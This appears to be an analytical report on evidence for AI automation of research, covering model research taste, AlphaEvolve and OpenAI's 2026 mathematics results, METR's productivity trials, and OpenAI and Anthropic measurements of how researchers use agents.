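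Opus 5.5 did best over 269 ideas. It correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time, and its R² was 0.49, meaning that its predictions captured about half of the variation in the results. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea it ranked highest would bring

√0.49 = 70%

of the gain from the best idea available, measured from the average idea. For Kimi K3, the weakest of the five, the figure is 36%.

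All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a gain of 1.2. A research group that relied on these predictions would avoid many failures but might pass over an unusually good idea because its predicted gain looked ordinary.

These results may somewhat overstate the models' ability. To get a wide range of outcomes, Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to worsen the score, and telling a harmful change from a helpful one is probably easier than ranking changes that were all meant to help. The competitions are also old and public, so the models' training data may have included accounts of what worked. However, the models' predictions were no more optimistic for their own ideas than for other models' ideas, so a bias toward their own ideas does not explain their errors.

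#### What past experiments add

People who work on a system for months develop a sense of what helps it. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can benefit in a similar way from records of past experiments. The researchers, several of them at Amazon, collected records of 2,653 experiments in nine settings, which had used about 172,000 GPU-hours. They asked Opus 5 to predict the results of further experiments, with and without some of these records.

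A rank correlation measured how well the predicted ranking matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. Records from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, records from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73, so some of what the model learned carried over to new settings.

One case shows why a model's general knowledge is useful too. A simple method that averages the results of similar past experiments predicted that a variant of Muon would improve a nanochat model by 0.018 bits per byte, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse by 0.036. Opus 5 predicted a loss of 0.035 without seeing any records of past experiments.

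Wang and colleagues also used the predictions to choose experiments in an autoresearch loop. When the loop was limited to 24 experiments, the best improvement was 15.8% larger if the predicting model began with records from the same setting, and 11.6% larger if the records came from other settings. On one of the pretraining tasks, raising the model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased the rank correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89. Some apparent lack of taste may therefore be inexperience with the particular system, which a company could remedy with records from its own archives.

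Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models predict the results of 1,173 experiments from their main study. They compared the models with a baseline that always predicts the next score will equal the last one. Models have closed about half the gap between that baseline and the best accuracy that random variation allows, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030. This is slow compared with a compute multiplier that doubles every 3 months, so the recent gains in taste may come more from how models respond to results than from how well they predict them.

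Making models think more between experiments may help them choose both ideas and experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a version of Opus 5 that had to keep reasoning until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions and listed conditions for stopping a run early. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no improvement.

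### Claude's next step and the researcher's

Anthropic has compared Claude's judgment with that of its staff on real work. It examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each of 129 sessions, it found a moment when the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step.

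Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The work is closer to everyday research than any of the benchmarks, and the rise suggests that newer models are better at avoiding dead ends. But nobody carried out the proposed steps, and the judge was also a Claude model.

Anthropic also acknowledges that it chose moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong, so a win rate above 50% does not mean that Claude has better judgment. In a footnote, it reports the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of these.

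The two results can be combined to see how often researchers would have to go wrong for Claude to come out ahead overall. If a fraction p of their decisions are detours, and the 20% applies to Mythos Preview, then Claude's suggestion is better in half of all cases when

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.5, so p = 0.30 / 0.44 ≈ 68%.

Anthropic doesn't report how often its researchers take detours, but a rate of two in three decisions would be high. A model with this record is more useful for giving a stuck researcher a second opinion than for replacing one who is doing well.

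## Cases in which AI systems found something new

An AI system with mediocre judgment can still find something new if it can make many attempts and check them quickly. AI systems have found faster programs and better learning rules this way. In autumn 2026, they also found algorithms that experts had believed impossible. This is the strongest evidence so far against the view that language models only recombine their training data.

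### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The system keeps a population of programs, each of which is a possible solution to the same problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it improves them:

1. A language model takes some of the better programs and changes them to make new candidates.
2. An evaluator, which the user usually supplies, runs each candidate and scores it.
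3. The best candidates join the population, and the cycle starts again.

Karpathy's autoresearch keeps only one program at a time. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve deliberately keeps a varied population of programs, for example by letting separate groups evolve side by side.

One of AlphaEvolve's best-known finds is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Anyone can confirm that the new method works by expanding the algebra.

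Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and kernels for matrix multiplication among its uses. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into pieces, which made one of Gemini's kernels 23% faster on average than the engineers' version. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of that time. An AI system found an improvement that was used to train a leading model, although it sped up the arithmetic without changing what the model learned.

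People contribute a lot to these results. The user writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which describes how mathematicians and other experts worked with AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months finding which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. A badly written evaluator gives high scores to useless programs, so some of the insight in a finished result may come from the people who worked out what to measure.

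*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method does not depend on Google's private models.

### TTT-Discover

AlphaEvolve keeps its language model's weights fixed during the search, whereas TTT-Discover, the system in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), keeps training its model on the single problem it is trying to solve. One of its problems came from a public competition to write a fast kernel for TriMul, an operation in programs that predict protein structure. The organisers supplied a reference program for checking the answers and scored them by running time.

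TTT-Discover's best TriMul kernel for H100 processors is moderately faster than the best human entry. The obvious way to compute TriMul is to run a series of small operations that each read data from memory and write it back. TTT-Discover's kernel combines many of these operations, so it accesses memory less often. It also converts numbers to a less precise format and uses Nvidia's own library for the largest multiplication. The human entry combines the early operations in much the same way but leaves the last ones separate, which may explain why it is slower.

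The program is new and beats every earlier human submission, but GPU programmers routinely use all of these techniques. Locus set its speedrun record with the same kind of change.

### A learning rule that no language model wrote

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour according to an update rule. Researchers normally derive such rules by hand. In a 2025 Nature paper, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a separate neural network produce the rule. Many agents learned to play 57 Atari games using the rules it produced, and the researchers adjusted the network's weights to raise the agents' scores.

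On the Atari games, the resulting rule beat the best hand-designed rules, including the one in DeepMind's own MuZero. It also did well on sets of games not used in the search. People chose the training games and decided what information the second network received, but they did not specify how an agent should learn.

The second network wasn't trained on research papers, so it can't have copied the rule from one. This shows that automated search can find a better learning method without drawing on the literature, but not whether a language model can. The rule consists of network weights, which are much harder for other researchers to understand and adapt than a formula such as Muon's.

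### OpenAI's results in autumn 2026

The evidence about language models comes mostly from mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results from a newer internal model on a wider range of problems. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a far larger collection of results, again from an unreleased model. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026), a specialist in computational complexity, counts 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems. He writes that if the proofs hold up, his field progressed more in a day than in the previous three decades.

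People contributed very little to most of these solutions beyond choosing the problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Some took far more computing. The Navier-Stokes problem took 10,000 agents and about a century of combined agent time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Fortnow notes that the model solved under 10% of the problems it received, so OpenAI must have given it at least 3,720.

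Many of the results, including all five below, have proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. People still have to check that the theorem written in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

| Problem | Best result before | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform of n numbers | About n log n operations | About n√(log n), with a proof that no linear circuit can do much better |
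| Multiplying two n × n matrices | About n^2.371177 operations | About n^2.25 |
| Satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | Experts conjectured that the time had to grow as 2^(cn), for some fixed c > 0 | Time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0 |
| Colours needed so that no two points one unit apart share a colour | At least five | At least six |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Undecided | False |

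The Hirsch conjecture concerns linear programming, the problem of getting the best total, such as a factory's profit, within a set of limits. The limits enclose a many-sided solid, and one of its corners is a best solution. Dantzig's simplex method, still widely used, moves from corner to corner along the edges. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Hirsch asked whether n − d edges are always enough to join two corners of a solid with n faces in d dimensions. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it needed only about 5% more edges than that. The new result shows that the number of edges needed can grow faster than any polynomial in n and d. Specialists had disagreed about what the answer would be.

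OpenAI's model also found the first efficient linear programming algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Earlier efficient methods could need more steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) places both results among major AI-driven advances in every area of mathematics, many of them on questions he had posed or studied.

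### How the multiplication algorithm works

Long multiplication pairs every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. Faster methods use the Fourier transform, which converts a list of numbers into another list of the same length. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *What AI math is like*, takes 1234 × 5678 as an example. If we transform both lists of digits, multiply them position by position and transform the result back, we get

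5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52, 32.

The 16, for instance, is 1 × 6 + 2 × 5. Carrying the tens then gives 7,006,652. The transforms take most of the time, so a faster transform would make multiplication faster.

The new algorithm starts from a list whose length is a product of different primes, such as 15 = 3 × 5. The 15 numbers can be placed in a 3 × 5 grid so that transforming every row and then every column transforms the whole list. With k primes, the grid has k dimensions. This arrangement is old, and algorithms that use it usually work along one dimension after another. The new algorithm works along all of them at once. Each small transform consists largely of steps that combine two numbers, and where these steps coincide along several dimensions, they form a Walsh transform.

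A Walsh transform acts on N = 2^k numbers at the corners of a k-dimensional cube. For each axis in turn, it replaces each pair of neighbouring numbers along that axis, a and b, with a + b and a − b. This takes k rounds of N operations, or N log₂ N in all. People had barely improved on that total. Alman and Rao (2022), in *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms From Matrix Non-Rigidity*, cut it to 23/24 of that number, which as far as they knew was the first improvement on the standard method.

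The new algorithm processes many cubes together and exchanges data between them partway through. Two cubes can be added or subtracted only when the algorithm has transformed them along the same axes. But a cube may start at any stage, provided it ends at the opposite one. If one cube starts a step ahead of another, a few additions and subtractions can swap their contents, so in principle the two need a total of 2k − 2 steps instead of 2k. With only two cubes the saving disappears, because bringing them to the same stage for the swap takes the two steps that the swap saved.

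Larger groups of cubes do come out ahead. Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, count the steps in one such arrangement, which outside contributors developed after OpenAI's release. It carries out transforms along a total of 239,886 axes while paying for only 239,134, so it saves

752 / 239,886 ≈ 0.31%.

The additions between cubes take extra computation, but the amount per number does not depend on how many axes a cube has, so they matter less as the cubes grow.

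The saving compounds, because the pieces that the arrangement pays for are themselves Walsh transforms, and the same trick can make them cheaper. Suppose a transform along r axes costs rᵗ per number, where t = 1 for the standard method. The trick keeps lowering t until the cost of the pieces equals the cost of the jobs they carry out:

Σ rᵗ over the pieces = Σ rᵗ over the jobs.

With this arrangement, that happens at t ≈ 0.99698. A cube of N numbers has log₂ N axes, so the total is about N(log N)^0.99698, which is less than N log N for large enough N.

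This makes a difference only for enormous N. With 2^1,000,000 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the universe, the saving would be about 4% even with no overhead. OpenAI's first version of the multiplication algorithm saved much less, since it lowered the exponent of log n by only 2⁻¹⁸². Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, nevertheless calls the improvement enormous. In the previous half-century, mathematicians had removed only a factor of log log n, which any fixed positive power of log n eventually outgrows.

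The Fourier result of 24 November goes much further, with a different method. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the algorithm processes many inputs together and predicts almost every output with a polynomial whose degree grows only as the square root of the number of axes. The places where the prediction will fail are known in advance, so the algorithm corrects those few outputs separately. For a million numbers, Maier calculates a saving of at most four to five times, before counting the unknown overheads. The theory ignores the time spent moving data in memory, which in practice is most of the running time.

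### How original the ideas are

Harvey is well placed to judge the multiplication algorithm, because he and Joris van der Hoeven found the previous best method, published in 2021. He thinks the new bound is plausible. He learned about it largely by questioning Claude Fable 5.1, and after two weeks he understood only a small part of the paper. The new algorithm builds directly on the 2021 method and uses several other techniques that are decades old. But specialists widely believed that n log n was the best possible, so a model that repeated the consensus would not have looked for anything faster.

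Old ideas are easier to tell from new ones in the colouring result. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four colours are not enough, using a network of 1,581 points that others later reduced to 509. OpenAI's proof rules out five colours by showing that any such colouring would imply another one with a special regularity, and that no such regular colouring exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, writes that he first assumed OpenAI had searched cleverly for a larger network. Mathematicians had studied regular colourings since at least 1981, but had not used them to settle the question for all colourings. Like Muon, the proof put known mathematics to a new use.

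Another of the October proofs is of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an approximate answer even slightly better than current methods give is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for much of her career, said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She had expected a proof to use a more natural code and still thinks one might. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to read it.

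The history of matrix multiplication shows the difference between refining a method and replacing it. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) lists the record exponents. Between 1990 and 2024, people lowered the exponent from about 2.376 to 2.371339. In August 2026, an AI-based optimiser from Google DeepMind lowered it by another 0.00016. Two months later, OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25, a drop of 0.12, which is more than 20 times the reduction people made in those 34 years.

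This level of originality is recent. The New York Times reports that in January 2026, OpenAI and the start-up Harmonic announced an AI solution to a problem posed by Paul Erdős, and some mathematicians pointed out that it was not very different from earlier human work. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow still expects that settling P versus NP, the most famous question in his field, will require techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. But he admits in the same post that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs in his papers within five years, and he says he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

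These results make it hard to defend a general claim that language models can only recombine known ideas, unless "recombine" is broad enough to cover most human mathematics. But the results do not show that models can invent better ways to train AI. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some uses to follow once people understand the ideas. Vitalik calls most of the recent AI-found algorithms "galactic", meaning that they outperform other algorithms only on inputs too large ever to occur.

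### Why discovery may come sooner in mathematics

Anyone searching for an improvement has to recognise one. In model training this takes repeated experiments. Suppose a change lowers the loss by d, and the loss varies between identical runs with standard deviation σ. For the difference between two averages to reach two standard errors, each version needs about

n = 8σ² / d²

runs. On the speedrun's optimizer track, σ is about 0.0013, so confirming a gain of 0.0005 takes about 54 runs of each version, and confirming half that gain takes four times as many. Even then, the change may not help a larger model.

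A proof has no such noise, so others can build on even a tiny gain without wondering if it was luck. Yao and Liu, who used OpenAI's Codex throughout their work, improved the saving in the exponent of the Fourier algorithm by 5.9 billionths, and Lean confirmed it. Their result holds for every length of input, so nobody has to test it again at a larger scale. When OpenAI released the November proof, a blogger rebuilt it within a day on a single Apple computer. The check took about four hours and correctly rejected a version of the theorem that the blogger had deliberately made false.

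Kernels come close to this standard. A program can quickly compare a kernel's output with that of a trusted version and measure its running time, and a kernel that runs faster on one H100 will run faster on every H100.

Easy checking also helps during training, before the search begins. Developers can train a model by rewarding it whenever it solves a problem, and Lean can confirm correct proofs automatically. The New York Times describes this kind of training as ideally suited to mathematics. Models may therefore do better in mathematics partly because they have had more useful practice, as well as because they can check their answers.

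### Where this explanation falls short

The deepest ideas have come from mathematics, while TTT-Discover's kernel combines operations much as a human programmer would. Easy checking therefore can't be all that matters, because kernels are easier to check than proofs. Running time gives every attempt a score, while Lean can only accept or reject a complete proof and gives little guidance to a model that is halfway there. One likely reason kernels have produced less original ideas is that the hardware limits how much faster they can run, which leaves little for an original idea to gain.

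Checking a proof isn't always easy either. According to Epoch AI, the proof about points one unit apart was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) shows that some of the October results had no Lean proof when OpenAI released them. The model must have reached these results largely by its own reasoning, without a computer confirming each idea along the way. Easy checking may matter more for training such a model than for any particular discovery.

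P versus NP also counts against the explanation. A computer could check a proof of it as readily as any other proof, but Fortnow says that none of the October results bring a proof closer. A model needs a promising idea to test before a reliable check can help.

The explanation would not predict two of the discoveries. Oh and colleagues found their learning rule through noisy experiments that took a lot of computation. But their method could calculate which direction to adjust the rule in, while most agents have to guess a change and wait for a score. The team of agents that designed Context-First DeltaNet worked on model design, using ordinary training runs. The design kept its advantage in a model nearly nine times larger, so slow and noisy tests do not rule out useful discoveries.

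The comparison between fields is also unfair to model design. OpenAI's October results came from an unreleased model that tried thousands of problems, while most published attempts to improve model training used public models on a few tasks. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) report in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that Anthropic released a paper on the satisfiability result soon after OpenAI's, so more than one company has systems that can do such work. A fairer test would give these systems thousands of open questions about model training and enough processors to try their answers.

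## Measurements of researchers working with agents

OpenAI's model produced most of its October results with almost no human help, but in everyday AI research people and agents work together. Asking the people who use agents is the simplest way to find out how much the agents help, but METR has shown that their answers can be badly wrong.

### The 2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on mature projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. The developers listed 246 tasks they intended to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Randomising made the two sets of tasks about equally hard on average, so a large difference in completion time was probably due to the AI. When AI was allowed, most developers chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models,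 running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and therefore 119 with it. A developer who knew how long the work had taken, and thought AI had saved 20%, must have believed that it would otherwise have taken

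119 / 0.8 ≈ 149 minutes,

which is about one and a half times the true figure. The slowdown itself is now history, because the models are obsolete. The error in judgment may have lasted longer, since a better model doesn't make it any easier to guess how long a task would have taken without one.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect on task time.

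METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A few such tasks can change the result completely. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI saves 47% of the time. If the developer leaves the last task out of the trial, the trial will find that AI saves no time.

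METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so it was hard to tell how long they had spent on the agent's task. One developer completed none of the tasks on which he was not allowed to use AI. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much more.

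The first trial had a milder form of the same problem. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he did not submit important or daunting tasks because he feared having to do them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects, where he thought AI might have helped more. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to well-defined tasks in familiar code, and AI may have been more useful for the developers' other work.

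### What the trials mean for Karpathy's reports

The developers in the first trial were slower with AI but thought they were faster. That bias is unlikely to explain Karpathy's October 2025 verdict that agents were "net unhelpful", because it would have made him overrate them. Like the developers, he was an expert working on code he understood thoroughly. The trial therefore makes his report more believable as a description of what agents did for him that month.

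The same trial should make us more cautious about what he reported later. He changed his mind and handed almost all of his coding to agents, which shows that he preferred to work that way but not how much faster he became. The developers in the first trial would also have said that AI was saving them time.

The nanochat records are much better evidence because anyone with the hardware could check the training times. But nobody measured how long Karpathy would have needed to find the agent's 20 changes himself.

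If self-reports are unreliable in general, his October verdict is also a little less reliable. The trial measured an average error among people who mostly liked their tools, but someone irritated by an agent's try-catch statements might remember the time it wasted better than the time it saved.

### Working faster and producing more of value

People can also judge their speed correctly and still overestimate how much more they achieve. A researcher might use an agent to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but wouldn't have built one without the agent. The project then gains only the value of the dashboard, rather than almost two days of the researcher's time.

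In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked instead about the value of their work, in three different ways, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. If the respondents misjudged their speed as badly as the developers in the 2025 trial, their real median would be about

3 / 1.5 = 2 times,

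though nobody knows whether the same correction applies to other people and newer tools.

Some evidence suggests that the answers were too high. The median respondent thought that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown in a different group. METR examined the seven people with the most extreme answers, who had each answered 10 times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

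### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

AI companies can measure their researchers' use of agents without surveying them. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, its agents had run for less total time than its people had worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that the figure means 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. A researcher could reach that total by running four agents for 6.2 hours each. The total also includes time from subagents, which other agents launch to handle parts of a job.

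Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misread this as more than three days of research output for every day that the human researchers worked. The measure is running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts for as much as one that spends eight hours solving the problem. Running time can also understate an agent's work, because an agent may do in ten minutes what takes a person a day.

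By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The median researcher's daily AI use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, also rose, from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top researchers' use at up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI presumably wouldn't devote so much computing to agents unless it found them useful, but it also has a strong interest in seeing how far heavy use can go.

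OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the agents. The median respondent would hypothetically trade 40% of their team for three months of access. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the remaining 60% would have to be at least

1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7 times

as productive with agents as without them for the trade to be worthwhile. This is within the range of METR's value estimates. It is still a self-report, and since nobody had to make the trade, a wrong answer cost nothing.

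Some of the September measurements reflect what the agents were doing. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's supply of processors had also grown a lot, so the increase in experiments wasn't due only to the agents.

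### How a classifier decides whether an agent succeeded

Running time says nothing about whether the work was any good, so OpenAI also estimates how often agents succeed. For the September report it used what it calls an agentic classifier, a language model that works as an agent to label other agents' tasks. The method has roughly these steps:

1. Estimate how long a person would have needed for the task, and put it in a band such as two to four hours.
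2. Look for a ground-truth outcome, meaning evidence of what actually happened.
3. Label the task a success, a failure or uncertain.
4. Record whether a person had to intervene.

OpenAI then leaves out the uncertain cases, so that

success rate = successes / (successes + failures).

If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

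The exclusion also affects which kinds of work OpenAI measures. It is usually clear whether an agent restarted a crashed training run, but a suggestion for a new optimizer might take weeks to prove right or wrong. The classifier would probably call the suggestion uncertain, and OpenAI would leave it out. The success rate therefore mostly measures how well agents carry out tasks whose results someone can check quickly.

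A language model can also misjudge an agent's work. It may accept a confident report that a bug is fixed when it isn't, or overestimate how long a person would have needed and put an easy task in a harder band. If newer agents write more convincing reports, their measured success could rise even if their work doesn't improve.

### Why the success rate doubled

OpenAI's November report gives success rates for tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI lists the changes:

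| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. These figures also leave out tasks that an agent finished with help. In its September report, OpenAI found that more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. An agent that needs one correction in a day's work is still useful, but someone has to be available to give it.

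The table may overstate or understate how much the agents improved, because researchers choose which tasks to give them, and OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing inference and serving code, the programs that run finished models for users.

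Imagine that agents do only these two jobs and never get better at either. If monitoring makes up a share m of their tasks, then

overall success rate = 0.79m + 0.25(1 − m).

Raising m from 10% to 39% would raise the overall rate from 30% to 46%. OpenAI's September report found that the use of agents to monitor runs rose notably between January and August, so some of the improvement may have come from this.

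The bias can also go the other way, because researchers who come to trust an agent may give it harder problems, which lowers its success rate even as it improves. OpenAI could separate changes in the agent's ability from changes in the tasks by giving each new model the same set of past tasks, or by calculating what the October rate would have been with March's mix of tasks. Much of the improvement is probably real, though the table can't show exactly how much. The rate doubled in seven months, and newer models also do much better on benchmarks under fixed conditions.

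The gap between 79% and 25% recalls Karpathy's complaint. An agent monitoring a run mostly looks for familiar signs of trouble. But serving code has to be fast and correct within a large private system, which probably has conventions that a model hasn't seen in public code. Agents may still be weak at fitting code into an unusual program a year after they failed on nanochat, although serving code could also be harder for everyone.

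### Carrying out research and having ideas

Most of OpenAI's figures concern execution, and only a few are relevant to whether agents can come up with new techniques.

| Measurement | What it counts | Relevance to new techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Running time | None |
| 46% unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks | Completion of tasks that researchers chose | Indirect, since new ideas need testing |
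| 79% success at monitoring training runs | Watching experiments for faults | None |
| 25% success at writing serving code | Building software | Indirect, since new methods often need unfamiliar code |
| Planning's share of agent output | Amount of text | Some, but plans are short |
| Interviews about the origin of ideas | Researchers' recollections | Direct, but based on a few cases |

In August, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the tokens OpenAI's agents wrote. This fits the company's statement that people set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. But planning would be a small share of the tokens even if agents did all of it, because a plan for a month of experiments may fit on one page while the code for them runs to thousands of lines.

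The interviews in the November report are more informative. The Rundown AI says that researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

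This is one of the few reports of an agent contributing ideas to a leading model's training. It would be more persuasive if we knew what the insights were. An agent could produce a key insight without inventing a technique, for example by working out why a training run was going badly. "Helped to generate" could also mean anything from proposing the idea to plotting the graph on which a person noticed it. OpenAI sells Codex, so it has a commercial interest in reporting such contributions, but the same researchers also complained about the agents' judgment and said that the ideas behind the earlier model were human.

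### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

Anthropic surveyed 18 of its researchers about Claude Mythos Preview, and four thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its harness. If these 18 were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of all staff who agreed would run from about 9% to 45%, so the opinion could be either rare or common among staff.

We also can't tell from it who was right, because respondents were forecasting what the model could do with a harness that didn't exist yet. The four people who had tried hard to automate their own work might know more than the other 14, or their enthusiasm might have biased their answers.

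Another survey asked heavy users how much more productive Claude made them. According to a LessWrong discussion started by wunan, one of Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) listed a median answer of 2 times and a mean of more than 3 times, which shows that a few people gave very high estimates. Commenters doubted the figures because of METR's first trial.

Anthropic's surveys have since grown from fewer than 20 people each for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to 130 in a Slack poll reported in the Mythos system card. A larger sample makes the average more precise but doesn't correct an error that most respondents share. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers, who may be less biased than the people whose productivity is being measured.

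Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that its models are safe. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the wording and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A survey limited to whether Claude could replace a researcher would miss a model that doubled everyone's output without replacing anyone.

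Anthropic now publishes measurements of partial automation. By the company's own index, Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it under supervision, about a 4 on Epoch AI's scale. In one example, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. Leading a repair like this has little to do with finding a new technique. The index weights tasks by the human time they involve, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

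Anthropic's staff also merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents alone more than doubled the staff's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

### METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR has tried to judge AI's effect on Anthropic's research from both outside and inside the company. In September 2026, it examined whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR called the evaluation preliminary. It had ten business days to test the model, and its tasks included the speedrun and a set of conceptual arguments.

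A day later, METR wrote down its view that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI R&D. This view left open how much the model could accelerate research with people still involved. METR based it on access to the model and the information Anthropic chose to share, and now refers readers to a later assessment that used much more internal information.

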